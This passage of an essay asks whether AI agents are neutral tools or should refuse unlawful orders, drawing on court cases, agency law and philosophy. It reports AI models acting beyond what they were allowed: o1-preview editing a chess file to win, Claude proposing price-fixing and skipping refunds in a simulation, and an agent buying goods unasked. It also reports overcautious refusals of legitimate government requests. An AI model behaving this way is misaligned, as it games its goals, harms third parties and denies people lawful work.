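To turn DJI's choice into an obligation for AI providers, a legislature would have to make them something like common carriers. The argument for doing so runs:

1. People will come to need AI agents as they once came to need the telephone.
2. A few companies supply the most capable ones.
3. Companies in that position should not decide who may use an essential service or what for.
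4. So AI providers should have a duty to serve everyone and carry out every order.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose applying some rules from the law of utilities, including duties not to discriminate, to the companies that control cloud computing and large models. They are mainly worried about a dominant company that favours its own products or squeezes businesses that depend on it. Their remedy would not oblige a model to obey illegal orders.

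The traditional grounds only partly support a broader duty. AI providers offer their services to the public, but their published use policies exclude some activities, and they do not depend on a public franchise as a railway or telephone company does. Market power is the strongest of the three grounds, but customers can currently switch providers, and some can run an open-weight model instead.

A duty to carry out every lawful order would also stop a provider from taking precautions that go beyond the law, such as refusing to answer a lawful but alarming question about how to make a virus more contagious. Developers would probably object to such a duty on free-speech grounds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a social media company's choices about which posts to show, but courts have not settled whether a model's output is similarly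 its developer's speech.

The argument's last step fails even if AI providers ought to be carriers, because carriers are only obliged to provide lawful services. A carrier rule could help a customer whom a provider drops for his politics, or whose lawful requests an agent refuses because its developer finds them distasteful. O'Keefe and colleagues share the worry that developers' values will override lawful requests. But the rule would not help a customer who wants an agent to forge invoices.

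### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the Department's use of Claude models with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". The Department had been using Claude under a special policy. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said this policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

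On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might compel it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The second threat came close to imposing a carrier's duty to serve, though for a single customer. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

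Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair procedure, and misapplied the first statute. She noted that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model. She also called the Department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

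The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on September 25. PJ Media's commentary on the decision, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), explains that the second statute is broader and covers actions by any person who could disrupt or manipulate the technology. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but considered them irrelevant. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and held that the Department could reasonably fear the company would design the model not to perform tasks the Department considered authorised and necessary. Claude had already refused some government requests. In one case, the ordinary commercial version refused requests from the CDC, the health agency,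 and Anthropic then worked to fix the refusals.

Both rulings still stood in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and complained that the decision "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

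### Whether the demand was for a neutral tool

The Department's position sounds like tool neutrality. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises it as a claim that once the Pentagon acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor means no harm. That is a reasonable argument for keeping an army's tools free of outside control. It would be stronger if Anthropic could have changed Claude inside the Department's systems during an operation, but Judge Lin found that it had no such access.

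Read literally, though, "all lawful uses" contradicts tool neutrality. A believer in tool neutrality would have asked for "all uses", since they want a product to carry out unlawful commands too. An agent that refused only illegal orders would fully satisfy the Department's clause. The two limits Anthropic defended went beyond existing law, so they are not an example of law-following AI. Someone could side with the Department against Anthropic and still want military agents to refuse unlawful orders.

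The difficulty is who decides what is lawful. If the Department decides and the agent always accepts its word, the agent will carry out illegal orders whenever the Department's lawyers are mistaken or its officials are lying. The agent would then behave almost exactly like a neutral tool, and the requirement of lawfulness would restrain only the people giving the orders. If the agent decides, a commander cannot be sure that it will perform a task he believes to be legal, and this uncertainty is what troubled the appeals court. A vendor that trained its agent to refuse illegal orders could be excluded under the same reasoning, since the agent might refuse something the Department considered authorised.

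As a compromise, the agent could presume that an official order is lawful and refuse only when it is plainly not, roughly as American military law expects of soldiers. This would leave most disputed cases to the Department's lawyers and still stop an agent from killing an election rival. It would not have satisfied Anthropic, which was worried about surveillance that might be legal. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, so the two sides were arguing mainly about who could rule those uses out.

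The dispute is also a poor precedent for private owners. The Department used Claude through Anthropic's partners, under terms it had accepted, and did not own the model. Neither court held that Anthropic had to supply an unrestricted version, and both left the Department free to buy from someone else, as customers ordinarily are when they dislike what a seller offers.

### Carriers, sellers and the four orders

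The farmer has the strongest claim to something like a common carrier's service if only one agent works with his tractor, for example because the manufacturer supplies that agent and blocks all others. He is then like a traveller in a town with one railway, and a legislature would have good reason to require the agent to perform any lawful repair. The legislature would have no reason to require it to permanently remove the emissions control.

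For the reader with the locked e-book, the sellers' cases matter more. The ban on selling lock-breaking tools covers those primarily designed or marketed for that purpose. A general-purpose agent that can do thousands of other tasks besides breaking a lock is more like the Betamax, and its provider might escape liability if it never advertised the ability. The provider may still prefer that the agent refuse, as a shop may decline to stock lock picks it could lawfully sell.

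Landlords have long asked utilities to cut off tenants, so utilities have rules for the landlord's order. Under Pennsylvania's rules, for example, a customer cannot stop service to a home where other people live just by asking. He must state in writing that the home is empty, or the occupants must agree. An electricity company is about as neutral as a business can be, yet it must check before it cuts off a tenant on a landlord's instructions. An agent that asked the landlord for the same confirmation would be following a utility's example.

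The post office will deliver a forger's invoices unopened and the telephone company will connect his calls to his victims, and neither is to blame for the fraud. But the forger wants an AI agent to write the false invoices, copy a supplier's letterhead and choose whom to send them to, and a carrier has never had a duty to do that for anyone.

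## Is a general-purpose AI agent a tool?

The tool-neutrality objection starts from the claim that an AI agent is its principal's tool, although an agent may do far more of a forger's work than a telephone line does. People who make this claim often add that tools are neutral. Philosophers have debated for decades whether they are, but that debate was mostly about a different question.

### Values in guns and bridges

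Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, defended the neutrality of tools in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He thinks values are what lead people to prefer one state of affairs and act to bring it about, so an object cannot have any. Anyone who believes that designers put values into objects must also explain how to find them there, and an engineer can measure every part of a gun and read all its drawings without finding one. Dozens of people with different aims may have worked on the design, so it is unclear whose values the gun would contain.

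One of Pitt's targets was Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), which describes the low overpasses above Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who ran public works in New York, gave some of them only nine feet of clearance, too little for a bus. According to his biographer, Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from the beaches. Winner concluded that a structure can keep enforcing a policy long after its builder has died. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the parkways were closed to buses anyway, so Moses did not need low bridges. Pitt argued that inspecting an overpass reveals its height and masonry, and that the prejudice can be found only in Moses.

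Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed a middle position in the same book as Pitt's essay. On their account, an object embodies a value if somebody designed it to serve that value and the design tends to do so. A childproof cap on a medicine bottle embodies safety, but a heavy book doesn't embody the value of holding doors open just because it makes a good doorstop. An agent whose developer trained it to refuse fraud would embody respect for other people's property, and one trained to do whatever its owner says would also embody a value, the owner's authority.

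None of these positions settles whether an agent is a tool, because having politics is different from acting on one's own. If Winner is right, an overpass has politics without doing anything, while a guard dog can bite people despite having little or nothing of a designer's politics. Even if Pitt is right about every object ever made, an agent might still commit a fraud that nobody asked for. His thesis is also no argument against refusals, since he traces every feature of a product to some person's decision, and that includes a developer's decision that an agent should refuse.

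### Four tests

It seems natural to blame a burglary on the burglar and not on his crowbar for several reasons. He decides how to use it and he breaks the door. After he has bought it, nobody else controls it. The crowbar also can't tell a burglary from a lost key. Each of these facts can serve as a test for other things:

- Who chooses the means?
- Who performs the unlawful act?
- Who controls the thing after the sale?
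- Can the thing recognise that an order is unlawful?

Suppose the owner of a café tells an AI agent to buy twenty chairs and "get the lowest price". The agent finds a supplier that gives charities 30 per cent off. It fabricates a charity's registration certificate, uploads it and buys the chairs at the discounted price. The owner wanted cheap chairs and never thought about charities.

| Thing | Who chooses the means | Who performs the unlawful act | Who controls it after the sale | Can it recognise an unlawful order? |
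|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | The user | The user | The owner | No |
| Spreadsheet | The user, who writes the formulas | The user, who files the false accounts | The owner, or the software company if he rents it | No |
| Autopilot | The pilot sets the course and the machine moves the controls | The pilot, in the eyes of the law | The airline, within limits set by the maker and regulators | No, though it may enforce fixed limits |
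| Guard dog | The handler gives commands and the dog does the rest | The dog bites, and the owner pays | The owner | No |
| AI agent told to "get the lowest price" | Largely the agent | The agent uploads the certificate, though it is not a legal person | The provider if it is hosted, the user if it runs locally | Often, with mistakes |

The autopilot is the best comparison for someone who thinks an agent is still a tool. It can fly for hours without anyone touching the controls, and people still call it equipment. American aviation rules make the pilot in command responsible for the flight. But an autopilot chooses among very few actions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that earlier software agents also worked within fixed constraints and had a finite set of possible responses. Agents built on large language models have no such set. Desai and Riedl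 compare two chess machines. A machine limited to the board and the moves will try to win by the rules. One that can reason more broadly and act beyond the board might distract its opponent or grab extra computing power, while still pursuing the goal its programmer gave it.

Aircraft also show that a tool can overrule the person operating it. In normal flight, an Airbus airliner's computers prevent the pilot from pulling the nose up so far that the wings stall. Boeing has generally preferred limits that a pilot can override with extra force. The two companies disagree about whether the pilot or the computer should have final control in an emergency, and calling both aircraft tools does not resolve that disagreement.

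A guard dog is more like an AI agent than a hammer is, because it decides some things for itself. The law doesn't treat dogs as offenders, but it doesn't treat them quite like hammers either. In many American states, the owner of a dog that bites someone must pay damages even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Lawmakers have responded to property that acts on its own by making owners more responsible for it. They could not have required breeders to sell dogs that refuse to bite unlawfully, because dogs can't tell which bites are unlawful.

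An agent can often recognise an unlawful order. To do so, it only has to respond differently to "make a certificate for our charity" and "make a certificate for a charity that doesn't exist", because the second is fraud. It doesn't have to be conscious or understand law as a judge does. Current models make many mistakes about this, as the tests on cybersecurity students showed, but a crowbar can't do it at all. Nobody decided that crowbars should be neutral, since no other kind could be made. A company that builds an agent able to recognise fraud has to decide what the agent does next, so making it obey is a design choice.

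The agent also looks much more like a tool when its order is explicit than when it is open-ended. If the café owner had told it to forge the certificate, he would have chosen the means himself, and criminal law would probably treat the fraud as his own act, much as it treats a theft as the act of the adult who sends a small child into a shop to steal. Unlike a tool, however, the agent may still recognise that the order is illegal.

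### Instruments in the law of agency

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, states in a comment on section 1.04 that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

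Kolt (2025) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites only one article in support. He lists scholars on both sides. Some would apply agency law when people use a computer as they would use a human agent, while others think the result would be unrecognisable as agency. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for agency law gets stronger as a system gets more autonomous. Simon Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful when systems become more autonomous, because a principal is not liable when an agent goes beyond its actual or apparent authority.

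Chesterman's point ought to worry an owner who hopes that calling the agent a tool will protect him. If the café's agent were a human buyer, the owner might argue that he never authorised her to forge anything. He cannot argue this about a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. He is left with the consequences of what the agent did, and the supplier will want its 30 per cent back. He would probably not be guilty of fraud, which requires intent, so there may be nobody to punish for what looks like a deliberate crime.

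Kolt uses agency law to identify problems and leaves aside whether courts should apply it to software. He writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but *actors*", and gives the example of a user who orders one to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without specifying which methods are acceptable. In a later article, *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026), he argues that the legal label matters less than the behaviour. A start-up's agents might scrape websites in breach of the sites' terms of service or send investors misleading forecasts, and whatever their legal status, they will in practice either comply with the law or violate it. He notes that recent Californian and New York statutes on advanced AI refer to models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

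Desai and Riedl want to keep calling AI agents tools. They describe the agents as "fundamentally software" and argue that software lacks agency in the legal sense, however much it behaves like an agent. They fear that talking about software as a person will lead people to give it rights and let its owners escape liability. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in a similar way after its website's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not want to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

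Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a position between these two in "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions" (2024). They accept that AI programs have no intentions, and worry that people could escape laws that depend on intent by having a program act for them. They propose judging the program by objective standards, for example by presuming that it intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and holding the people and companies behind it to those standards. Desai and Riedl complain that this language encourages readers to attribute human capacities to software, though they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin ultimately ask which people should be responsible.

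These scholars disagree more about vocabulary than about blame, which they would all place on people and companies. Those who insist that agents are software do not conclude that agents should obey every order. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) distinguish an "errant tool problem", in which an agent exceeds its user's wishes, from a "bad tool problem", in which it helps a malicious user do more damage, faster. They evidently see nothing odd in a tool that refuses an illegal order, since they expect developers' safety training to make agents refuse many such users and write that "The principal's authority never supersedes the law."

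### Product or service

Courts have had to classify AI as a product or a service to decide what a plaintiff must prove. American law often makes the seller of a defective product liable without proof of negligence, but someone who sues over a bad service usually has to prove it. Software has never fit either category well.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversing with invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son took his own life. The company argued that it provided a service. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, allowed most of the suit to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher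 court reviewed her reasoning. It is unclear how her distinction would apply to an agent, because the forged charity certificate is a piece of writing, but the supplier's complaint would be about what the agent did with it.

The European Union has answered the question in law. Its Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that appear after the sale while it still controls the product, for instance by sending out updates. The directive would not help the furniture supplier, because it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh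 Hawley introduced in September 2025, would also class AI systems as products.

Product law has never been based on the idea that a thing should do whatever its buyer wants, though believers in tool neutrality may welcome these laws because they treat the agent as a thing. When a court applying the directive judges whether a product is defective, it must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, which may include misuse. If an agent is a product, its manufacturer has more reason to build in safeguards than if it were merely a service.

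### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American case on whether an agent counts as its user concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that when the customer asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

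Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued it in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon claims that Perplexity agreed to pause in 2024, then started again and disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. Schoen's bank customers had disguised their browsers similarly. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted to block the assistant because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

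Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation to obtain information from it. The customers had given the assistant their permission, but a precedent favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a website may shut out a third party even if users have shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the law and barred its assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

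On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The judges held that Amazon would probably lose its hacking claim because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs instructions from the user and from Perplexity's servers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). They also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, where Schoen had worked, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

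This is the best judicial support so far for calling an agent a tool. The court treated the assistant roughly like a browser, as software that helps a customer visit Amazon. But *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the court was deciding a new question on the facts in front of it. Those facts included the data's route through the customer's own computer. Another court might decide differently if an agent ran entirely on its provider's servers and shopped while the customer slept.

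On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal in its case against Perplexity, FindLaw reports. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. By December 1, the trial court had trimmed the new complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Amazon wins those claims, the same assistant might count as its user's tool on some devices and as an intruder on others.

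Even a complete victory for Perplexity would lend little support to the tool-neutrality objection. The dispute is about outside control, namely whether a shop may keep out an agent its customer has chosen. Here, as with Deere's repair software, the company that wants control has a competing business to protect. In November Amazon announced that its own assistant would soon complete purchases for customers by text message, a few weeks after it blocked Meta's rival agent (CNA, *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*). A customer may have good reason to resent that. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling would not require Comet to obey if she ordered it to pay with a stolen card, and the court's reasoning suggests that she would be the one committing the crime.

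### The best case for "still a tool"

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, made the case most bluntly in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010). She argued that people own robots, design them and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so people should take responsibility for what robots do. In her view, describing a robot as a person invites its makers and owners to blame the machine.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly describe modern AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They expect people to do so by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. On this view, an agent's autonomy is largely a setting that its owner can change. The café owner could have capped the agent's spending, barred it from uploading documents, or asked to approve the order before it went through, and if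 he did none of these things, he set up his tool badly.

They also doubt that a model can recognise misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. They therefore think the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in the filters that scan incoming mail. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things. Doctorow made a similar point to the hackers in Berlin.

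This is a good argument about orders whose purpose the agent can't see, but it has little bearing on an order to forge a charity certificate. An agent that works for weeks with its owner's email and accounts will also usually know more about his purposes than a chatbot that receives a single request.

The "still a tool" view is persuasive as an account of responsibility, and advocates of law-following AI can accept it. It is much weaker as an argument for obedience. In 2010 Bryson helped to write a set of principles of robotics for a British research council. The first principle is that robots are "multi-use tools". The second is that humans are the responsible agents, and that designers should make robots comply with existing law as far as is practicable. The group saw the two principles as compatible, and it is hard to find a contradiction.

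### Actions nobody ordered

AI agents surprise the people who set them up fairly often, which should be rare if autonomy is only a setting. In early 2025 a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, one of the first commercial agents, to find him cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen without asking him, for $31.43 including taxes and fees. The purchase was lawful, but he had not told Operator to make it.

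Researchers have also seen agents cheat. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to win a game against a powerful chess program. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that recorded where the pieces were, giving themselves a winning position. Desai and Riedl's second chess machine is therefore no longer hypothetical, though the models tested are now old.

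The closest match to the café's chairs is a test by Andon Labs, which has AI models run simulated vending-machine businesses. In February 2026 the company reported that it had told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a simulated year. The model proposed price-fixing to competing machines, which is a crime in the United States when real firms do it. It also promised customers refunds and did not send them. Nobody had suggested either method. But "whatever it takes" is a strong hint, and the model sometimes wrote as if it knew it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved better with real customers.

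In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or a little under one run in six if each happened in a separate run. These tests don't predict the rate for ordinary users, whose orders and permissions will be different, and an unsanctioned action isn't necessarily illegal. Still, the count is too high to assume that an agent will use only the methods its principal had in mind.

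The vending agent's price-fixing differed from an ordinary tool malfunction because it was a way of doing the job better. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that tools have always malfunctioned, and a chainsaw does kick back without an order from anyone, but it does its job worse when that happens. A careless owner might have been pleased with the vending agent's profits. Permissions help if somebody foresees the method and blocks it. The café owner could have banned uploads, but he used an agent so he would not have to think through every way of buying a chair.

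The evidence therefore counts against calling an agent a mere tool when its orders are open-ended. It does not show that the agent is a person or that its owner is not responsible. It also applies less to explicit illegal orders, because the owner has supplied the method himself.

### How tool-like the agent is in each order

The farmer's agent is closest to an autopilot. He decides to disable the emissions control, and the agent operates repair software that already limits what the agent can do. The reader who asks her agent to unlock her e-book leaves it more to decide. It might break the lock on her copy, or it might find that downloading a pirated copy is quicker. Downloading one is a different violation from the one she asked for and might put her in more trouble.

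When a person uses an AI agent to forge an invoice, the person chooses the crime, but the agent does most of the forging. To make the invoice convincing, the agent would have to use information about what an honest one looks like. A human accomplice who did as much would struggle to persuade a jury that he was only a tool, like a pen.

The landlord needs hardly any of these abilities. If the building has a remotely controlled meter, his agent only has to send one command, and an ordinary switch would do as well. The agent is more of a tool here, in choosing means and performing the act, than in any of the other three cases. Unlike a switch, it may have access to the lease and to the tenant's message that morning asking the landlord to leave the power on.

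## Service provider or employee: what hired helpers owe the law

If the landlord's building has no remotely controlled meter, he has to send someone to the basement to cut off the tenant's electricity. Whether he sends his caretaker or hires an electrician, that person also has to decide whether to do it, and the landlord's order will be a weak defence. Courts have centuries of experience with people who act on others' orders. Their rules are a useful comparison for anyone who doubts that an AI agent is merely a tool, because the human helpers it might replace are mostly employees or independent service providers.

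### The lawful-instructions rule

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the summary of case law that classes computer programs as instruments, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit and, in section 8.09, to comply with "all lawful instructions." Neither duty extends to breaking the law. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, an agent need not follow an order that could expose him to legal penalties, or one that the principal has no right to give. A contract to do something unlawful is unenforceable, and an agent who obeys an illegal order is personally liable for what he does.

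Agency law frees a human helper from any duty to obey an illegal order. Criminal law and tort law also forbid him to carry it out, as they would anyone else. Under agency law alone, a bookkeeper could refuse to forge an invoice but wouldn't have to.

Today's AI agents have no legal duties, so the second rule does not apply to them. The first is still relevant to their owners, because an owner who could never require his bookkeeper to commit fraud can hardly cite the law on helpers as the reason his software must do it.

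### Employees who refused

The freedom to refuse an illegal order means little if an employer can dismiss anyone who uses it. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason unless the worker was hired for a fixed term. California's courts first limited that power in a case about perjury.

A local branch of the Teamsters union employed Petermann as a business agent for as long as his work was satisfactory. In 1955 a committee of the state legislature summoned him to testify. According to his complaint, the union's secretary-treasurer told him to give false answers and, the day before the hearing, told him that his work was "highly satisfactory". Petermann answered truthfully, and the union dismissed him the next day.

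In *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), the California Court of Appeal judges had to assume that Petermann's account was true because the trial judge had ruled for the union without hearing evidence. They held that he could sue. They accepted that fear of prosecution would often stop an employer from asking for perjury and an employee from committing it, but thought the civil law should discourage perjury too. They reasoned that if a job could depend on committing a felony, both sides would have an incentive to break the law.

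The oil company Arco dismissed Gordon Tameny in 1975 after 15 years. He had managed its relations with independent petrol stations around Bakersfield, and he alleged that Arco had pressed him to "threaten [and] cajole" them into keeping their prices at or below a level it had chosen, which would have broken antitrust law. Arco's records gave incompetence as the reason for his dismissal. By the time the Supreme Court of California heard the case, *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980), Arco admitted that an employee in his position could sue for breach of contract and disputed only whether he could also sue in tort, which would allow him to seek punitive damages. The court ruled that he could, and held that an employer's authority "does not include the right to demand that the employee commit a criminal act". One judge dissented because he thought only the legislature should create such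 exceptions.

In 1997, years after Tameny's case, the US Supreme Court stopped treating price ceilings imposed by a supplier as automatically illegal, partly because they can benefit customers. Motorists in Bakersfield might have paid less if Tameny had done as he was told. A defender of tool neutrality can fairly cite his refusal as upholding a dubious rule, and a law-following agent in 1975 would probably have refused too.

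Most other states now protect employees who refuse to commit crimes. Even Texas, which otherwise gives employers wide freedom to fire workers, made an exception in 1985 for a deckhand who said he was fired for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water. The exception covers only workers fired solely for refusing to commit a crime.

### Lawyers, accountants and other independent providers

Under the Restatement, a helper is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work. The Colorado Judicial Branch's notes on jury instructions similarly describe an employee as someone who must work as the employer directs. An independent provider agrees to produce a result and mostly decides how to produce it.

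Independent providers often have professional duties too. The rules for American lawyers forbid them to help a client do something they know is criminal or fraudulent, though they may explain the legal consequences. Lawyers must withdraw if continuing to act for the client would involve them in a crime. Accountants' professional code forbids them to knowingly misrepresent facts, even if a client wants them to. Oregon Realtors, a trade association, tells real estate agents that their duty of obedience does not require them to do anything illegal or unethical.

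Most providers can also turn a client away because they dislike his plans. English barristers are an exception, because their "cab-rank rule" generally requires them to accept any client who offers a proper fee for work in their field, however unpopular the client is. This is about as close as a profession comes to common carriage, but barristers still may not mislead the court for a client.

Employees and independent providers thus have much the same duty when an order is clearly illegal. They differ over lawful orders they find distasteful. An employee has to carry these out or leave, whereas a lawyer can usually decline the work. O'Keefe and colleagues' law-following AI is more like the employee, since it does whatever its principal lawfully wants. A company whose agent refuses lawful requests on ethical grounds is claiming the wider discretion of a professional. The company may have good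 reasons for this, but it cannot justify these refusals by the rule that employees need obey only lawful instructions.

The comparison also depends on how a person uses the agent. Someone who dictates every step treats it like an employee, while the café owner who asked only for the lowest price on chairs treated it more like a contractor. A hosted agent resembles a temporary worker, who takes instructions from the client but must still follow the staffing agency's rules, whereas a locally run agent has no equivalent of the staffing agency.

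### How a helper without duties could shift harm

O'Keefe and colleagues use the law on human helpers to argue for built-in refusals:

1. Agency law lets people act through helpers and keep the benefits.
2. It developed on the assumption that helpers have their own duty to obey the law and are liable if they break it.
3. This assumption helps to stop principals from profiting while other people bear the costs of what their helpers do.
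4. An AI agent has no such duty.
5. So unless its designers make it follow the law, its owner can use it to shift harm onto others in ways that a human helper would have made harder.

How much harm the owner can shift onto others depends on his order. If he explicitly tells the agent to commit fraud, he is still guilty of fraud, and his victims can still sue him. Without a human helper, though, they lose a second person to sue and, more importantly, a second person who might have refused. They may still get their money back if the owner is solvent and easy to find, but they are worse off if he is abroad, bankrupt or anonymous.

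The gap is wider when the owner only sets a goal. An employer must usually pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of her job, even if he did not order them. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort. If a human buyer had forged the charity certificate to get cheap chairs, the café would probably have been liable, because she committed the fraud for the business. If an AI agent forged it and the law regards the agent as incapable of committing a tort, the café would not be liable under this rule.

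Courts or legislatures could close that gap without requiring agents to refuse orders. They could treat an agent's actions as its owner's, or judge them by objective standards, as Ayres and Balkin suggest. The harm-shifting argument is therefore a strong reason to reform liability, but it supports refusals only where compensation is a poor substitute for preventing harm, as it would be for a tenant without heating in January.

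### Do employees refuse for their own sake?

A defender of tool neutrality can reply that human helpers are a bad comparison. An employee may refuse an illegal order because he could go to prison for obeying it, and because his employer should not force him to violate his conscience. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and nobody has shown that it has a conscience. If those are the reasons an employee may refuse, they give an agent no reason to disobey its owner.

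This reply is partly right, because the rule that frees an agent from orders that could expose him to penalties does protect the agent. Petermann and Tameny both sued for their own losses, and an AI agent has no wages to lose. Their cases don't give software a right to refuse.

Suppose a prosecutor had promised Petermann immunity for anything he told the committee. He would have had no punishment to fear, but it's hard to imagine the court deciding that the union was entitled to have him lie, because the judges relied on the public's interest in truthful testimony. In Tameny's case, the court wrote that an employer's duty not to dismiss an employee for refusing to commit a crime does not depend on any promise in the contract. The law imposes that duty to carry out the policies behind the criminal statutes.

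Conscience doesn't explain the cases either. An employee who refuses to lie only because he expects to be caught has the same protection as one who refuses out of honesty. A sincere moral objection often doesn't protect an employee. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, objected to testing a medicine for infants that contained a lot of saccharin. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled against her in 1980 because she could not identify a clear public policy that the work would have violated.

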